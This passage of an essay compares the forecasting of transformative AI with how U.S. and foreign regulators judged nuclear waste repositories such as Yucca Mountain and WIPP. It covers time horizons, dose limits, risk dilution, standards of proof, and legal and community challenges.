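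Forecasts of transformative AI differ from the forecasts experts have been tested on in subject as well as time horizon. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations by predicting technical progress and did much worse on politics and culture, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how well they do on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. A good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecast of next year's AI research, but a much weaker reason to trust their date for a transformed economy, which also depends on *r*, on regulators and on how quickly firms reorganise.

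### Averaging forecasts that contradict each other

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. Averaging such views might give a median date that neither side thinks likely. Suppose one group gives transformative AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, a 5% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2050, and a 5% chance of arriving later or never. Another group gives the same outcomes 5%, 5% and 90%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 47.5%, 5% and 47.5%. Its median falls between 2031 and 2050, a period to which each group gives only a 5% chance.

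The objection is right about the median but not about the probabilities. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which, the chance of heads is 50%, even though neither kind of coin lands heads half the time. Similarly, 47.5% by 2030 is a reasonable estimate for someone who can't tell which AI model is right. The volcanologists' combined mean also matched none of their ten individual means, but DOE still learned from it that it had to model an eruption.

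DOE needed only one number to compare with a threshold, and all ten volcanologists had estimated the same quantity. AI forecasters would first have to agree on which event to forecast, which may be difficult for those who, like Kapoor and colleagues, expect a long series of changes in institutions. People also use AI forecasts for decisions that depend on the date. A funder who planned research around a median of about 2040 would finish too late if the first group is right and hurry needlessly if the second is. The funder would do better to see both forecasts and the weight given to each, and look for work that is useful in either case.

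## How claims change with distance in time

Forecasters usually make claims about next year and claims about 2050 in the same form, as a date or a probability. Most repository regulators, by contrast, accept less exact evidence, allow a higher radiation dose or switch to another measure as the period lengthens.

### Why 10,000 years

EPA's 1985 general standard for repositories limited total releases over 10,000 years. EPA set the limits so that a repository with 100,000 tonnes of heavy metal, mostly uranium, would cause at most 1,000 fatal cancers in that time, or one every ten years on average. A separate limit on doses to individuals covered only the first 1,000 years. After a court questioned the shorter period, EPA extended it to 10,000 years in 1993.

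EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) gives three reasons for choosing a period of 10,000 years. EPA feared that uncertainty would become too large after that, expected no exceptionally large geological changes before then, and thought a shorter period would not separate good sites from bad ones. Over 1,000 years, all the sites it had modelled seemed to contain the waste about equally well, because the canisters still worked and groundwater moved slowly.

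At Yucca Mountain, the last reason is also an argument against a 10,000-year limit. DOE expected its canisters to last so long that most of the radioactive material would not reach populated areas within that time. The limit would therefore mainly test the canisters and reveal little about the mountain.

In 1995, a National Academy of Sciences committee advised the EPA to judge Yucca Mountain at the time of highest risk, whenever that occurred in the roughly one million years that the geology should stay stable. In *Assessing Compliance*, a chapter of its report, the committee found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years and disputed the idea that uncertainty always grows with time. Much of the uncertainty about the rock exists because scientists can sample it in only a few places, a problem that is the same for year 100 and year 100,000.

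Uncertainty about the canisters may even shrink at later dates. If they could last anywhere from 5,000 to 50,000 years, nobody can say how many will be leaking in year 10,000, but all will have failed by year 100,000.

EPA nevertheless kept the 10,000-year period in its 2001 standard for Yucca Mountain. It limited the dose during that period to 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. DOE also had to calculate and publish the peak dose after that period, but no limit applied to it.

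EPA argued that over hundreds of thousands of years, ice ages would come and go and humans might even evolve, so any assumption about who receives a dose would become arbitrary. It also wanted to be consistent with WIPP and with its rules for hazardous waste injected underground, which must stay in place for 10,000 years. It thought a 10,000-year period would focus attention on the parts of a repository that designers can control.

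### A second limit, to a million years

A federal court struck down the 10,000-year cutoff in 2004, because Congress had required EPA to follow the Academy's findings. EPA then had to write a standard covering up to a million years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* calls this the first federal attempt to regulate public health that far ahead.

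In 2005 EPA proposed to keep the limit of 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and to allow 350 after that. It based the higher figure on the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley, near the site, and Colorado. People near the repository would then receive no more radiation in total than Coloradans already do. Most commenters opposed the higher limit. EPA's final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), lowered it to 100 millirem and no longer relied on the comparison with Colorado. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the new limit in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

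EPA chose 100 millirem because international guidelines recommend it as the limit for the public's yearly dose from all human-made sources except medicine, and many countries use it. Critics objected that regulators normally allow a single facility only part of that total. EPA replied that Yucca Mountain has no other significant sources nearby. This is true today, but EPA was assuming that nobody will build one for a million years, which is a hundred times as long as the future-states assumption has to hold at WIPP.

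EPA also argued that models cannot reliably distinguish small doses so far ahead. To test this, it set the number of leaking canisters in a simplified model of the site so that the average dose in year 10,000 was 15 millirem. When it ran the model on to the time of the peak dose, the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles grew about a hundredfold.

The test is good evidence that uncertainty about rock and water grows over time. But EPA kept the number of leaking canisters fixed, so the test could not show whether uncertainty about the canisters shrinks, as the Academy's committee had suggested it might.

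The rule also simplifies the later part of the calculation. DOE must consider earthquakes, volcanic intrusions, corrosion and a wetter climate for the whole million years, but it can assume a constant climate after year 10,000, so it doesn't have to guess when each ice age will come. EPA fixed the end at a million years to prevent endless argument in a licensing hearing about when the peak dose occurs.

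Kessler, Swift and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations on Postclosure Aspects of Generic Standards for the Permanent Disposal*, propose dropping the later limit and setting numerical limits for the first 10,000 years only. From then until a million years, the builder would have to show that nothing is likely to make the repository behave very differently. This avoids false precision, but it might allow a dose that was already rising slowly in year 10,000 to keep rising, because the repository's behavior would not have changed.

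### Changing the measure instead of the limit

The table compares the rule for Yucca Mountain with four foreign approaches. The Finnish, Swedish and French entries are based on EPA's 2008 account, and the Swiss entry is based on Nuclear Engineering International's *Mountain peaks*.

| Country | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Yucca Mountain) | 15 millirem a year, to 10,000 years | 100 millirem a year, to a million years |
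| Finland | 10 millirem a year, for at least several thousand years | Limits on releases of radioactive material |
| Sweden | Numerical analysis of effects on people and the environment, for 1,000 years | Assessment of several ways the repository and its surroundings could develop |
| France | 25 millirem a year, for at least 10,000 years | The same figure, as a reference value |
| Switzerland | Fixed limits on dose and risk | The same limits |

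Finland limits radiation doses for as long as its regulator thinks human exposure is predictable enough. After that, it limits how fast radioactive material may escape into the surface environment. For example, a safety assessment published by SKB for the Finnish site compares doses with the limit only for the "environmentally predictable future", and separately calculates the flow of radioactivity to the surface.

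A dose is roughly the release rate multiplied by the dose each released unit would cause. The release rate depends on the canister, the clay and the rock. The dose per unit depends on where the water comes up, whether people drink it and what they grow with it. If the release rate is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the dose per unit by a factor of 100, the dose may be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. A builder who has to meet a limit on releases, rather than on doses, has to deal only with the factor of 10.

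The Finnish regulator still needs some idea of how releases affect people in order to set the limits. But it makes that judgment once, in public, and the builder cannot adjust it to get a better result.

For spent fuel, Swedish guidance extends the risk analysis beyond 1,000 years to cover at least one glacial cycle, or about 100,000 years. The builder should then continue for as long as the analysis helps to improve the repository, up to a million years. The figures for these distant periods mainly help the builder choose between designs. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) likewise advises using very long-term dose and risk estimates to compare options rather than to measure harm to health.

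### Whether distant people deserve the same limit

EPA estimates that a person who receives 15 millirem a year has a yearly risk of fatal cancer of 8.6 in a million, and that one who receives 100 millirem a year has a risk of 57.5 in a million. Over 70 years, the risks are about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 250. The rule therefore permits nearly seven times as much risk for someone living 11,000 years from now as for someone living 9,000 years from now.

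By contrast, Britain's former Health Protection Agency (HPA) recommended that people alive at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now. The Academy's committee described equal risk across generations as one way to treat them fairly, but left the choice to society.

EPA accepted that the present generation has obligations to later ones, but saw no agreement on what they are, how long they last or whether they change over time. Its best argument for a limit of 100 millirem after 10,000 years was that regulators accept that dose for the public today, so the rule does not expose people in the far future to something everyone now considers unsafe. But people near a repository get a stricter limit for the first 10,000 years, and EPA still had to explain why people living later should not get the same protection.

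Uncertainty alone is a weak reason for a higher dose limit. The limit applies to the average of the calculated doses, which already weights pessimistic results by their probability. An average of 100 millirem means more expected harm than an average of 15, however uncertain both figures are. Engineers usually respond to uncertainty with more caution, for example by making a bridge stronger when they are unsure how much load it will carry.

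EPA had a better case if the doses projected for the distant future do not really measure harm. A higher limit would then allow for poor models without permitting more harm. International guidance cited by EPA makes this argument, and warns against reading the allowance as weaker protection for future generations. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would use the higher limit to decide whether to license the repository, and no other dose limit would protect someone living in year 200,000.

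Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, gave a different reason for a higher limit in Senate testimony in 2006, speaking for himself. EPA had already assumed that someone would always live above the most contaminated water, and Fri thought that combining this assumption with a limit of 15 millirem for a million years risked being too cautious. His objection is reasonable, but EPA could also have addressed it by basing its assumption on a more typical person.

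DOE's 2008 licence application put the peak average dose at about 2 millirem a year, so the repository as DOE modelled it would have met the stricter limit for the whole million years. If no site could have met that limit, there would have been a strong practical argument for loosening it, because the waste would otherwise have stayed on the surface, where its safety depends on guards and maintenance.

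Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to ask for a different kind of evidence about the distant future, as Finland and Sweden do, but it does much less to justify a higher average dose.

### How an average can hide a certain harm

Suppose a repository will certainly release waste once, in one of ten equally likely periods that do not overlap. Anyone living nearby during that period receives a dose of 1 unit, and nobody receives a dose in the other nine.

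Analysts who run a model many times will find a dose of 1 in about a tenth of the runs for each period, and a dose of 0 in the rest. The average dose in each period is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

The average dose never rises above 0.1, so the repository would meet a limit of 0.5, even though somebody receives a dose of 1 in every run. This effect is called risk dilution. If the analysts instead average the highest dose from each run, they get 1.

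With *n* equally likely periods, the peak of the average is 1/*n*. If the analysts become less sure of the date of the release and spread its possible dates over 20 periods, the peak falls to 0.05, and the repository looks twice as safe because they know less about it. The median, which EPA proposed in 2005 for the period after 10,000 years, would hide the release. In any given period, more than half of the runs give no dose, so the median is always 0.

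The figure of 0.1 is still the correct expected dose for a person who will live in one of the periods without knowing when the release will happen, because they have a 10% chance of a dose of 1. Nobody lives through all ten periods, so averaging the highest doses would overstate this person's risk. This is the main argument for the American practice of comparing the limit with the peak of the average. But 0.1 does not measure how badly the release would affect the people who are there when it happens.

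Dilution is usually milder in a real assessment because thousands of canisters fail at different times and leak for long periods, so the doses in different runs overlap. The effect is strongest for brief events with an unknown date, such as an earthquake that breaks many canisters at once. A report for SKI, then Sweden's nuclear regulator, lists risk dilution among the choices that can change a calculated risk independently of how the repository performs.

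Averaging doses across runs can hide peaks that occur at different times. Analysts can guard against this by publishing the highest dose from each run alongside the average curve, or by calculating the dose for several fixed dates. WIPP's limit on total releases also avoids the problem for any release within 10,000 years, because it counts the same in year 500 as in year 9,000.

### Near and distant AI forecasts

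AI forecasters could also change what they forecast as they look further ahead. For the next year or two, they can forecast effects on people, such as how many workers will use AI, because laws and firms will change fairly little and forecasters can soon check their answers. For 2040, it may be more useful to forecast what AI systems will be able to do and treat their effect on wages separately, since wages will also depend on laws and firms that do not exist yet. This resembles Finland's change from doses to releases, but it removes less uncertainty because society also influences how capable AI becomes.

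Averaging over possible arrival dates can also hide how severe an event would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is certain to put 20% of a country's workers out of work for one year, equally likely to be any year from 2030 to 2039. For each year, the average forecast is that 2% of workers will be out of work, and the median is zero. A government that saved enough to support 2% of workers would have a tenth of what it needed when the year came. The forecaster should separately report the 10% chance of the event in each year and the 20% of workers who would be out of work if it happened. Wider disagreement about the date would lower the yearly average but would not make the event less severe.

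Forecasters cannot use the same time periods as repository assessments. EPA could treat 10,000 years as a single period partly because rock changes slowly, but extensions of METR's trend differ more than sevenfold after two years, depending on the doubling time assumed. Forecasters may need to change measures after two or three years, and to reconsider when to do so as new systems appear. The question of fairness also differs, because most of the people whom AI will affect in 2040 are already alive. A looser safety standard for 2040 than for 2027 would give many of the same people less protection later in their lives, so doubts about what we owe to distant generations could not justify it.

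## What regulators accepted as proof

A regulator has to accept or reject a calculation that nobody will live to check, whatever period the standard covers. EPA accepted the calculation for WIPP in 1998 and has reaffirmed that decision after each of DOE's four later applications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff completed a similar review of Yucca Mountain, but the Commission never ruled on a licence.

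### Reasonable expectation

In its 1985 standard, EPA wrote that proof of a repository's future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". It asked instead for a reasonable expectation, based on the record before the regulator, that the repository will meet the limits.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor if it has "reasonable assurance", the usual phrase in nuclear licensing, that the plant will not endanger the public. EPA avoided this wording because it thought people associated the phrase with more confidence than very long projections allow. Operators can test a reactor's pumps and shut the plant down if something goes wrong, but nobody can do this for a repository thousands of years after it is sealed.

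Under EPA's 2001 standard for Yucca Mountain, a reasonable expectation does not require absolute proof, but DOE may not leave out an important process just because it is hard to quantify. DOE should also consider the full range of defensible values, not only extreme ones. The Commission first proposed to require reasonable assurance throughout, but then adopted reasonable expectation for the period after closure and kept reasonable assurance for the years of operation.

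EPA applies this standard of proof at WIPP by requiring the average of the calculated curves to meet the release limits, though individual curves may exceed them. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 1 unit, and 90 runs of a model give a release of 0.1 units while 10 runs give 5. The average is 0.59, so the repository passes. It would fail if every run had to meet the limit.

DOE must also show with 95% statistical confidence that the average meets the limits. This requirement covers only the error from running the model a limited number of times, so meeting it does not establish 95% confidence that WIPP is safe. If results vary with a standard deviation *s*, the error in an average of *n* random runs is about *s*/√*n*. Running the model 30,000 times instead of 300 would make this error ten times smaller, even if the model were badly wrong.

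### EPA's verification test

DOE applied for certification on 29 October 1996. Between December and the following July, EPA sent seven letters requesting more information. It did not declare the application complete until May 1997, which started the one year that Congress had allowed for the review.

DOE's model had almost 1,600 parameters. EPA examined 465 of them in detail and had doubts about 58, because DOE had not documented any evidence for them or its records supported different values. EPA then tested those 58, mostly by changing one at a time, and found that 27 had a significant effect on the results.

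DOE justified some of the 58 parameters with better documents. For significant parameters it could not justify, EPA chose the values and had DOE repeat the whole calculation with 300 new simulations. In this Performance Assessment Verification Test, average releases were about three times as high as in the application but still less than a tenth of the limits.

The test was a serious check because it changed many inputs together, which can reveal combined effects that separate tests miss, and because members of the public had suggested many of the new values. But DOE ran it with its own models, so it could not reveal an error in how those models represented the repository. When a commenter pointed out that EPA's sensitivity analysis had not varied the underlying models either, EPA agreed. The agency relied mainly on a panel of independent experts to review the models.

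The panel accepted all the models except the one for spallings, the solid waste that gas pressure would push up a borehole. It found that this model left out some of the ways gas could drive waste to the surface. DOE then did more experiments and built a more realistic model, which always predicted smaller releases than the original. The panel concluded that the original model still did not represent the future repository accurately, but that its results were reasonable and probably too high. EPA accepted the results on that basis.

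In a licensing decision, a regulator can sensibly use an overestimate to judge whether releases will stay below a limit. But EPA's confidence that it had an overestimate came mostly from DOE's second model. EPA had also built its own simple model, which commenters criticised, and it decided that DOE's analysis was better.

EPA was less willing to accept pessimism for its own sake. One commenter wanted DOE to assume that drillers near WIPP would use compressed air at the highest rate predicted for the whole country. EPA refused, saying that an assessment based on worst cases would not reasonably measure how well WIPP could contain waste.

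### One formal elicitation

DOE's application included no formal expert elicitation, even though Sandia had spent years developing the method. DOE said 149 parameters came from "professional judgment", which EPA's rules did not recognise as a source. Inputs had to come from data, experiments or a formal elicitation, and DOE could use elicitation only where it could not reasonably collect the data.

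DOE improved its records in response, and EPA decided that they adequately supported 148 of the 149. The exception was the size of the waste particles after the drums and their contents had decayed. Particle size affects how much waste can be carried up a borehole by gas. Nobody could measure it in waste that had not yet decayed, so EPA told DOE to ask experts.

DOE held the elicitation on 5–9 May 1997, with EPA staff observing. The experts produced a model that predicts particle sizes from the processes expected in the repository, and DOE used it in the verification test. EPA later audited the experts' qualifications, the meeting records and how DOE had used their results.

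WIPP's certification thus relied on formal elicitation for one physical quantity. Scientists' judgment still affected many other inputs, because they had to decide which experiments were relevant and how far to extrapolate the results. EPA allowed this as interpretation of data. Distinguishing it from formal elicitation is reasonable, but anyone who counts only the formal elicitations will greatly underestimate how much the assessment depended on judgment.

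### Turning assumptions into conditions

EPA certified WIPP in May 1998 with four conditions. Each concerned something DOE had assumed or promised but not yet done.

| Subject | Situation in the application | EPA's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Closures between groups of waste rooms | DOE offered four designs without choosing one | Build the most robust design, using concrete made with salt |
| Quality assurance where the waste is packed | Only Los Alamos had shown that it had a working programme | No shipments from another site until EPA approves its programme |
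| Contents of the waste | DOE had shown adequate controls only for some stored debris at Los Alamos | No other waste until EPA approves the controls for it |
| Markers and archives | DOE might not settle parts of the design until 100 years after closure | Submit an earlier schedule and evidence that the plan is feasible |

About 65% of the waste did not exist yet and could not be inspected, so DOE had calculated releases for waste within certain limits, including a minimum amount of metal and maximum amounts of water and cellulose materials such as paper. EPA's second and third conditions were meant to ensure that the actual drums would stay within these limits. EPA also sent auditors to DOE's Carlsbad office, Sandia and the contractor that ran the plant, because most of the evidence about quality control was in their files.

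These conditions deal with uncertainty by prescribing what DOE must do rather than by improving the forecast. EPA could order DOE to use a particular kind of concrete, so DOE did not have to predict which kind would be used. EPA could do this only for things DOE controls, which excludes the actions of future drillers.

EPA's approval of a packing site did not guarantee that its drums were safe either. The drum that burst in 2014 came from Los Alamos, the first site EPA approved, although the original approval covered debris and this drum held a different kind of waste.

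Regulators can also change their conditions. In 2014 EPA allowed DOE to replace the concrete closures with a simpler design that uses mined salt. According to DOE's *Supplement Analysis for the Proposed Action* (2026), its 2019 application then assumed no closures at the entrances to four of the panels. DOE calculated that this and its other changes would have little effect on releases, and EPA recertified the plant.

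### Credit for markers and archives

DOE also asked EPA to accept a forecast of human behaviour. It proposed to surround the waste with an earth bank 10 metres high and put up 48 granite monuments with warnings, most of them in seven languages. It would also bury thousands of small markers and send records to archives. DOE argued that these measures would reduce drilling and mining at the site by 99% during the period from 100 to 700 years after closure.

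EPA's rules allowed DOE some credit for the effect of warnings over several hundred years, but DOE could not assume that warnings would prevent every intrusion. It also could not assume, as it could elsewhere in the assessment, that all of society would stay as it is. EPA's *CARD No. 43 Passive Institutional Controls* describes the evidence DOE offered and why EPA rejected its request for credit.

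DOE first compared its designs with ancient structures and inscriptions, and estimated that the monuments would last at least 4,000 years and the archives at least 1,000. It then assumed that government would keep controlling drilling, companies would keep checking records, and people in the industry would still read today's English. Under these assumptions, the warnings could fail only if a company with a valid lease drilled in the wrong place.

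DOE estimated how often this happens by asking people who knew the local industry. They recalled at most five such cases among 429,000 wells in the Permian Basin, the larger oil region that includes the Delaware Basin, a failure rate of about 0.00001. DOE raised the rate a thousandfold, to 0.01, to allow for other uncertainties.

EPA agreed that the monuments would probably survive for 700 years and that somebody would probably be able to read them. It still refused the credit, partly because DOE had not used a formal elicitation. DOE had written the proposal itself and sent it to three reviewers, whereas EPA's rules for elicitation require at least five experts. The earlier panels on future societies and markers did not help DOE's case, because DOE had never asked them to judge this design.

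EPA mainly objected that DOE had treated its assumptions as facts. DOE concluded that drillers would understand the warnings because it had assumed they would still read English. It supported that assumption by noting that scholars can still read *Beowulf*, a poem about 1,000 years old, but EPA pointed out that hardly anyone else can read the original.

DOE had also left out mistakes by officials. New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group had found that DOE documents overlooked two active leases and a gas well inside the site's boundary, or treated them inconsistently. In 1996 somebody drilled a well on a nearby lease that DOE had bought in 1978 to prevent private drilling.

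Another weakness of the well count was that it relied on memory. No agency kept records of wells drilled in the wrong place, so DOE divided the number people remembered by a number from official files. Even a perfect count would have measured only how often mistakes happen while the permit system works, not how likely the system is to survive.

To justify the 99% figure, DOE would have needed to be almost certain that the controls would last. Suppose there is a probability *q* that all the controls stop working at some point in the 600 years, and that any time is equally likely. If they fail, they are missing for half the period on average, so the expected reduction in drilling is at most 1 − *q*/2. A 99% reduction therefore requires *q* to be no more than 2%, which means at least 98% confidence that no war, political collapse or loss of records would end the protection before year 700.

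The refusal had a limited effect on the whole assessment. At the 1996 drilling rate, the expected number of boreholes into the waste during those 600 years was 0.35, which gives about a 30% chance of at least one. The credit would have cut that chance to about 0.3%. But it would have reduced the expected number over the full 10,000 years by only 6%, from 5.8 to about 5.5. The effect on releases would have been somewhat larger, because the waste is most radioactive in the early centuries.

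EPA left DOE free to apply again with a proper elicitation. Any new request would have to go through a formal rulemaking with public comment.

### Recertification and its legal limits

Congress required DOE to show every five years until decommissioning ends that WIPP still complies. DOE has to report what has changed, and EPA takes public comments for at least 30 days before it decides. EPA (2006) stressed in its first recertification that it was not reconsidering the decision to open WIPP.

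Congress also exempted these decisions from rulemaking and judicial review, so EPA does not have to repeat the full procedure it used in 1998, and opponents cannot ask a court to overturn a recertification. Withdrawing approval is harder than renewing it, because EPA must go through a rulemaking to change or revoke the certification. It can suspend the certification more quickly if public health is threatened.

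The five-year interval has also become longer. In August 2023 EPA agreed to count the five years from the date it last declared an application complete. This moved the next deadline to 26 November 2026, more than seven and a half years after the 2019 application. EPA said the extra time would allow more experiments and discussion with the public. The later deadline also delays the next full update of the drilling rate, which has been rising quickly.

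Los Alamos was preparing data for the new application in 2025. As of early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have announced a filing, so it was unclear whether DOE had filed on time.

EPA has continued to question the plutonium experiments described earlier. After a second visit to Los Alamos in April 2025, it still rejected the data from tests with magnetite. It said it might accept newer results from tests with iron metal if the laboratory can show that the radiation levels and the ratio of plutonium to iron were realistic. In the same review, EPA was satisfied with the laboratory's records on microbes that can carry plutonium.

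DOE can also request changes between recertifications. In March 2024 it asked to use two replacement panels but submitted calculations for a repository with 19 panels, because it expected to ask for seven more later. EPA had DOE separately analyse a 12-panel repository, with only the two replacements added. After the rerun described earlier, EPA (2025) approved the two panels in July 2025 and found "a reasonable expectation" that WIPP would comply. It left the issues specific to 19 panels for a later report. This kept DOE from getting an early endorsement of the much larger plan, which DOE now expects would keep WIPP open until after 2083. In 1998, EPA expected WIPP to close in about 35 years.

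### Yucca Mountain and Finland

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff reviewed DOE's 2008 application for Yucca Mountain in a five-volume *Safety Evaluation Report*. In the volume on safety after closure, published in October 2014, the staff found that DOE had met the requirements, including the dose limits for a million years and the single-borehole test. The staff had developed its own performance assessment model to prepare for the review, so it was more independent than EPA was when EPA reran DOE's models.

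In January 2015 the staff nevertheless recommended against authorising construction, because DOE lacked the required land and water rights and a supplement to the environmental review was unfinished. The staff's technical findings were also only one side of the case. Nevada and other parties had raised about 300 objections, and the Commission's judges suspended the hearing before deciding them. The Commission therefore has not approved Yucca Mountain, although its staff found that the site met the safety requirements.

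Finland divided its decision into stages. The government approved the project in principle in 2000, and parliament ratified this in 2001. Posiva then studied the rock from underground before it applied for a construction licence in 2012. STUK concluded in 2015 that the evidence was good enough to start building, but identified questions that Posiva had to answer before it could operate the repository. The government granted the operating licence 11 years later.

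At each stage, STUK had to decide only whether the evidence justified the next step, and Posiva could learn from the tunnels before putting any fuel in them. But refusal becomes harder as the project advances. By 2026 Finland had a nearly finished repository and no comparable alternative. STUK's long involvement gave it detailed knowledge of the project, but also meant that refusing at the end would have raised questions about its earlier approvals.

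### Can anyone validate such a model?

Some earth scientists think regulators and builders claim too much for these models. The best-known criticism is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz. They argue that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true, because scientists never know all the conditions that affect the system. A model may also match observations for the wrong reasons, since two errors can cancel out or several models can fit the same data.

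In many aquifers, for example, steady groundwater levels depend on the ratio of the water soaking in to the rock's permeability. If a modeller doubles both, the predicted levels stay the same, but the water flows twice as fast. A model that matches the water level in every well could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about how soon contamination will arrive. Another kind of measurement, such as the water's age, might reveal this error, but other combinations of errors could remain undetected.

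Oreskes and colleagues object to the word "validated" because it suggests that a model has passed a final test. They accept that agreement with many different observations is a reason for more confidence in a model, and that models can show which measurements would be most informative.

The mineralogist Rodney Ewing applied similar criticism to repositories. In *Performance Assessments of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (1999), Ewing and the hydrologist Leonard Konikow debate the question with Martin Tierney and Rob Rechard, who had worked on WIPP's assessments at Sandia. Ewing and Konikow accept that an assessment helps organise research, but call it essentially unscientific. They think doubts about the basic models can be so large that the results are reliable only for short periods.

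Tierney and Rechard partly agree. They describe a performance assessment as an engineering analysis, which uses existing knowledge to help someone make a decision rather than to discover how nature works. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since a regulator has to decide somehow, but a wrong model could still lead to the wrong decision.

In 2016 Ewing wrote about WIPP again, with Cameron Tracy and Megan Dustin, in the *Nature* article *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository*. DOE was considering sending tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium there, and they wanted a new safety assessment first. They argued that the 2014 accident had shown how hard it is to predict failures, that the plutonium's chemistry needed more study, and that using a century-long average for the drilling rate underestimated drilling during an oil boom. They also noted that the 10,000-year compliance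 period is less than half of plutonium-239's half-life.

EPA's later reviews answer part of this criticism. For its 2022 recertification, EPA examined less favourable assumptions about the chemistry of plutonium and similar elements, separately and together with changes to the rock and salt. Its 2025 review of the replacement panels used a higher drilling rate than DOE had. WIPP met the limits each time. But EPA did not extend the calculation beyond 10,000 years or abandon the 100-year average, because its own regulations set both. More evidence that WIPP complies will therefore not satisfy critics who think those regulations set the wrong test.

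### How much the approvals establish

A finding of compliance can be correct even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. EPA had to decide whether DOE had followed the required method, supported its inputs and obtained an average below the limits. Reviewers could check all of this in 1998. The rules did not require them to verify that people will drill at the assumed rate, which they could not have done.

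The approvals provide some evidence about the real repository. EPA repeatedly replaced DOE's inputs with less favourable ones and WIPP still passed, so the result probably does not depend on one optimistic number. But the margin is smaller than it first appeared. Calculated releases were less than a tenth of the limits in EPA's 1997 test, but about a fifth to a quarter of the limits in its 2025 calculations, which used a different layout and newer data. The salt had not become less safe, but EPA and DOE had changed their estimates of drilling, waste and plutonium chemistry, and the next application may change them again.

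A fourfold margin protects against errors that together raise releases by less than a factor of four. Nobody can say how likely a larger error is, because no repository has a 10,000-year record to compare with its assessment.

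## Whether courts and communities accepted the decisions

Yucca Mountain and WIPP both received favourable safety reviews, but only WIPP has taken any waste. A good assessment was therefore not enough to open a repository. People who argue about whether to accept such a decision usually appeal to one of four grounds:

- **Legal authority:** the body that decided had the power to do so and kept within it.
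- **Scientific quality:** the evidence and models were good enough for the decision.
- **Fair procedure:** people affected could see the case, challenge it and get an answer.
- **Consent:** people who live nearby agreed, usually through a referendum or their elected council.

A decision can meet only some of these criteria. Congress had the legal power to choose Yucca Mountain, for example, but Nevada never consented.

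### Who speaks for people not yet born

People who will live near a repository in 5,000 years cannot vote, check a model or sue, so others have claimed to speak for them. Ed Goedhart, who lived and worked 18 miles from Yucca Mountain in Amargosa Valley, was one of these people in the main court case about the site, the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). American courts hear cases only from people who face an "actual or imminent" injury, and EPA questioned whether Goedhart's environmental groups met this test. The judges accepted that radioactive material might not reach the valley's water for thousands of years, but decided that living next to 70,000 tonnes of buried waste was a sufficient injury.

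The ruling let a living neighbour raise a danger that would mostly affect later generations. But Goedhart's interests matched only those of future people in the same valley. The judges noted that 161 million Americans lived within 75 miles of a site where nuclear waste was temporarily stored. If Yucca Mountain never opens, some of the risk stays with those people and their descendants, whom Goedhart did not represent.

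Governments and builders make similar claims. World Nuclear News reports that when Finland licensed Onkalo, its environment minister spoke of "our responsibility across generations". The Finnish state will take over responsibility for the fuel once the repository closes, and Posiva must keep the essential records for it. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who opposed permanent burial, also appealed to future people and wanted to leave them a choice. These speakers may all be sincere, but each also has a position to defend now, and future people cannot correct them.

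### New Mexico's challenges to WIPP

Local leaders in Carlsbad had wanted WIPP since the 1970s, when the town's potash mines were declining. The state government was more doubtful, and it went to court because it had no veto.

In 1991 the Department of the Interior gave DOE permission to put waste in WIPP for tests. New Mexico sued, and in *State of N.M. v. Watkins* the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the plan. Congress then passed the 1992 law that set aside the land for WIPP and made EPA responsible for certifying the repository. EPA missed the law's October 1994 deadline for its certification criteria. According to EPA's *Response to Comments* (1996), New Mexico and a local campaign group both sued to make the agency finish them.

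After EPA issued the criteria, New Mexico, supported by Texas, challenged their content in the D.C. Circuit. In *State of N.M. v. E.P.A* (1997), the states argued that the criteria were too vague. For example, the criteria allowed DOE to claim that markers and archives would reduce drilling if it showed that they would "endure and be understood", but did not explain how to show this. The judges found the phrase "rather lucid" compared with other legal standards, such as what a "reasonable man" would do.

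The states also argued that EPA should not allow any credit for markers because nobody could predict whether they would work. The judges thought this argument helped EPA, because if nobody knew how to measure the effect, EPA could hardly specify a method, and it made sense to leave DOE to justify its own claim. They added that the states could repeat their argument when DOE applied for certification. The objection failed in court, but EPA then refused the credit.

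New Mexico also challenged the choice of site. Under EPA's general rules, builders should avoid places with valuable minerals, but WIPP is surrounded by oil, gas and potash. The state wanted DOE to compare the site directly with places that had no such resources. According to ELR's *New Mexico v. EPA*, a legal summary, the court instead let EPA weigh the site's overall advantages and disadvantages and concentrate on whether predicted releases met the limits. EPA had prescribed a drilling rate to avoid guessing about future society, and that rate now also helped justify putting a repository in an oilfield.

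New Mexico lost on every point in court in 1997, and a federal judge allowed the first shipment in March 1999. But the state's earlier lawsuit had kept waste from arriving until an outside regulator had reviewed the plant, and the state still controlled the permit for hazardous chemicals.

### Nevada and the choice of Yucca Mountain

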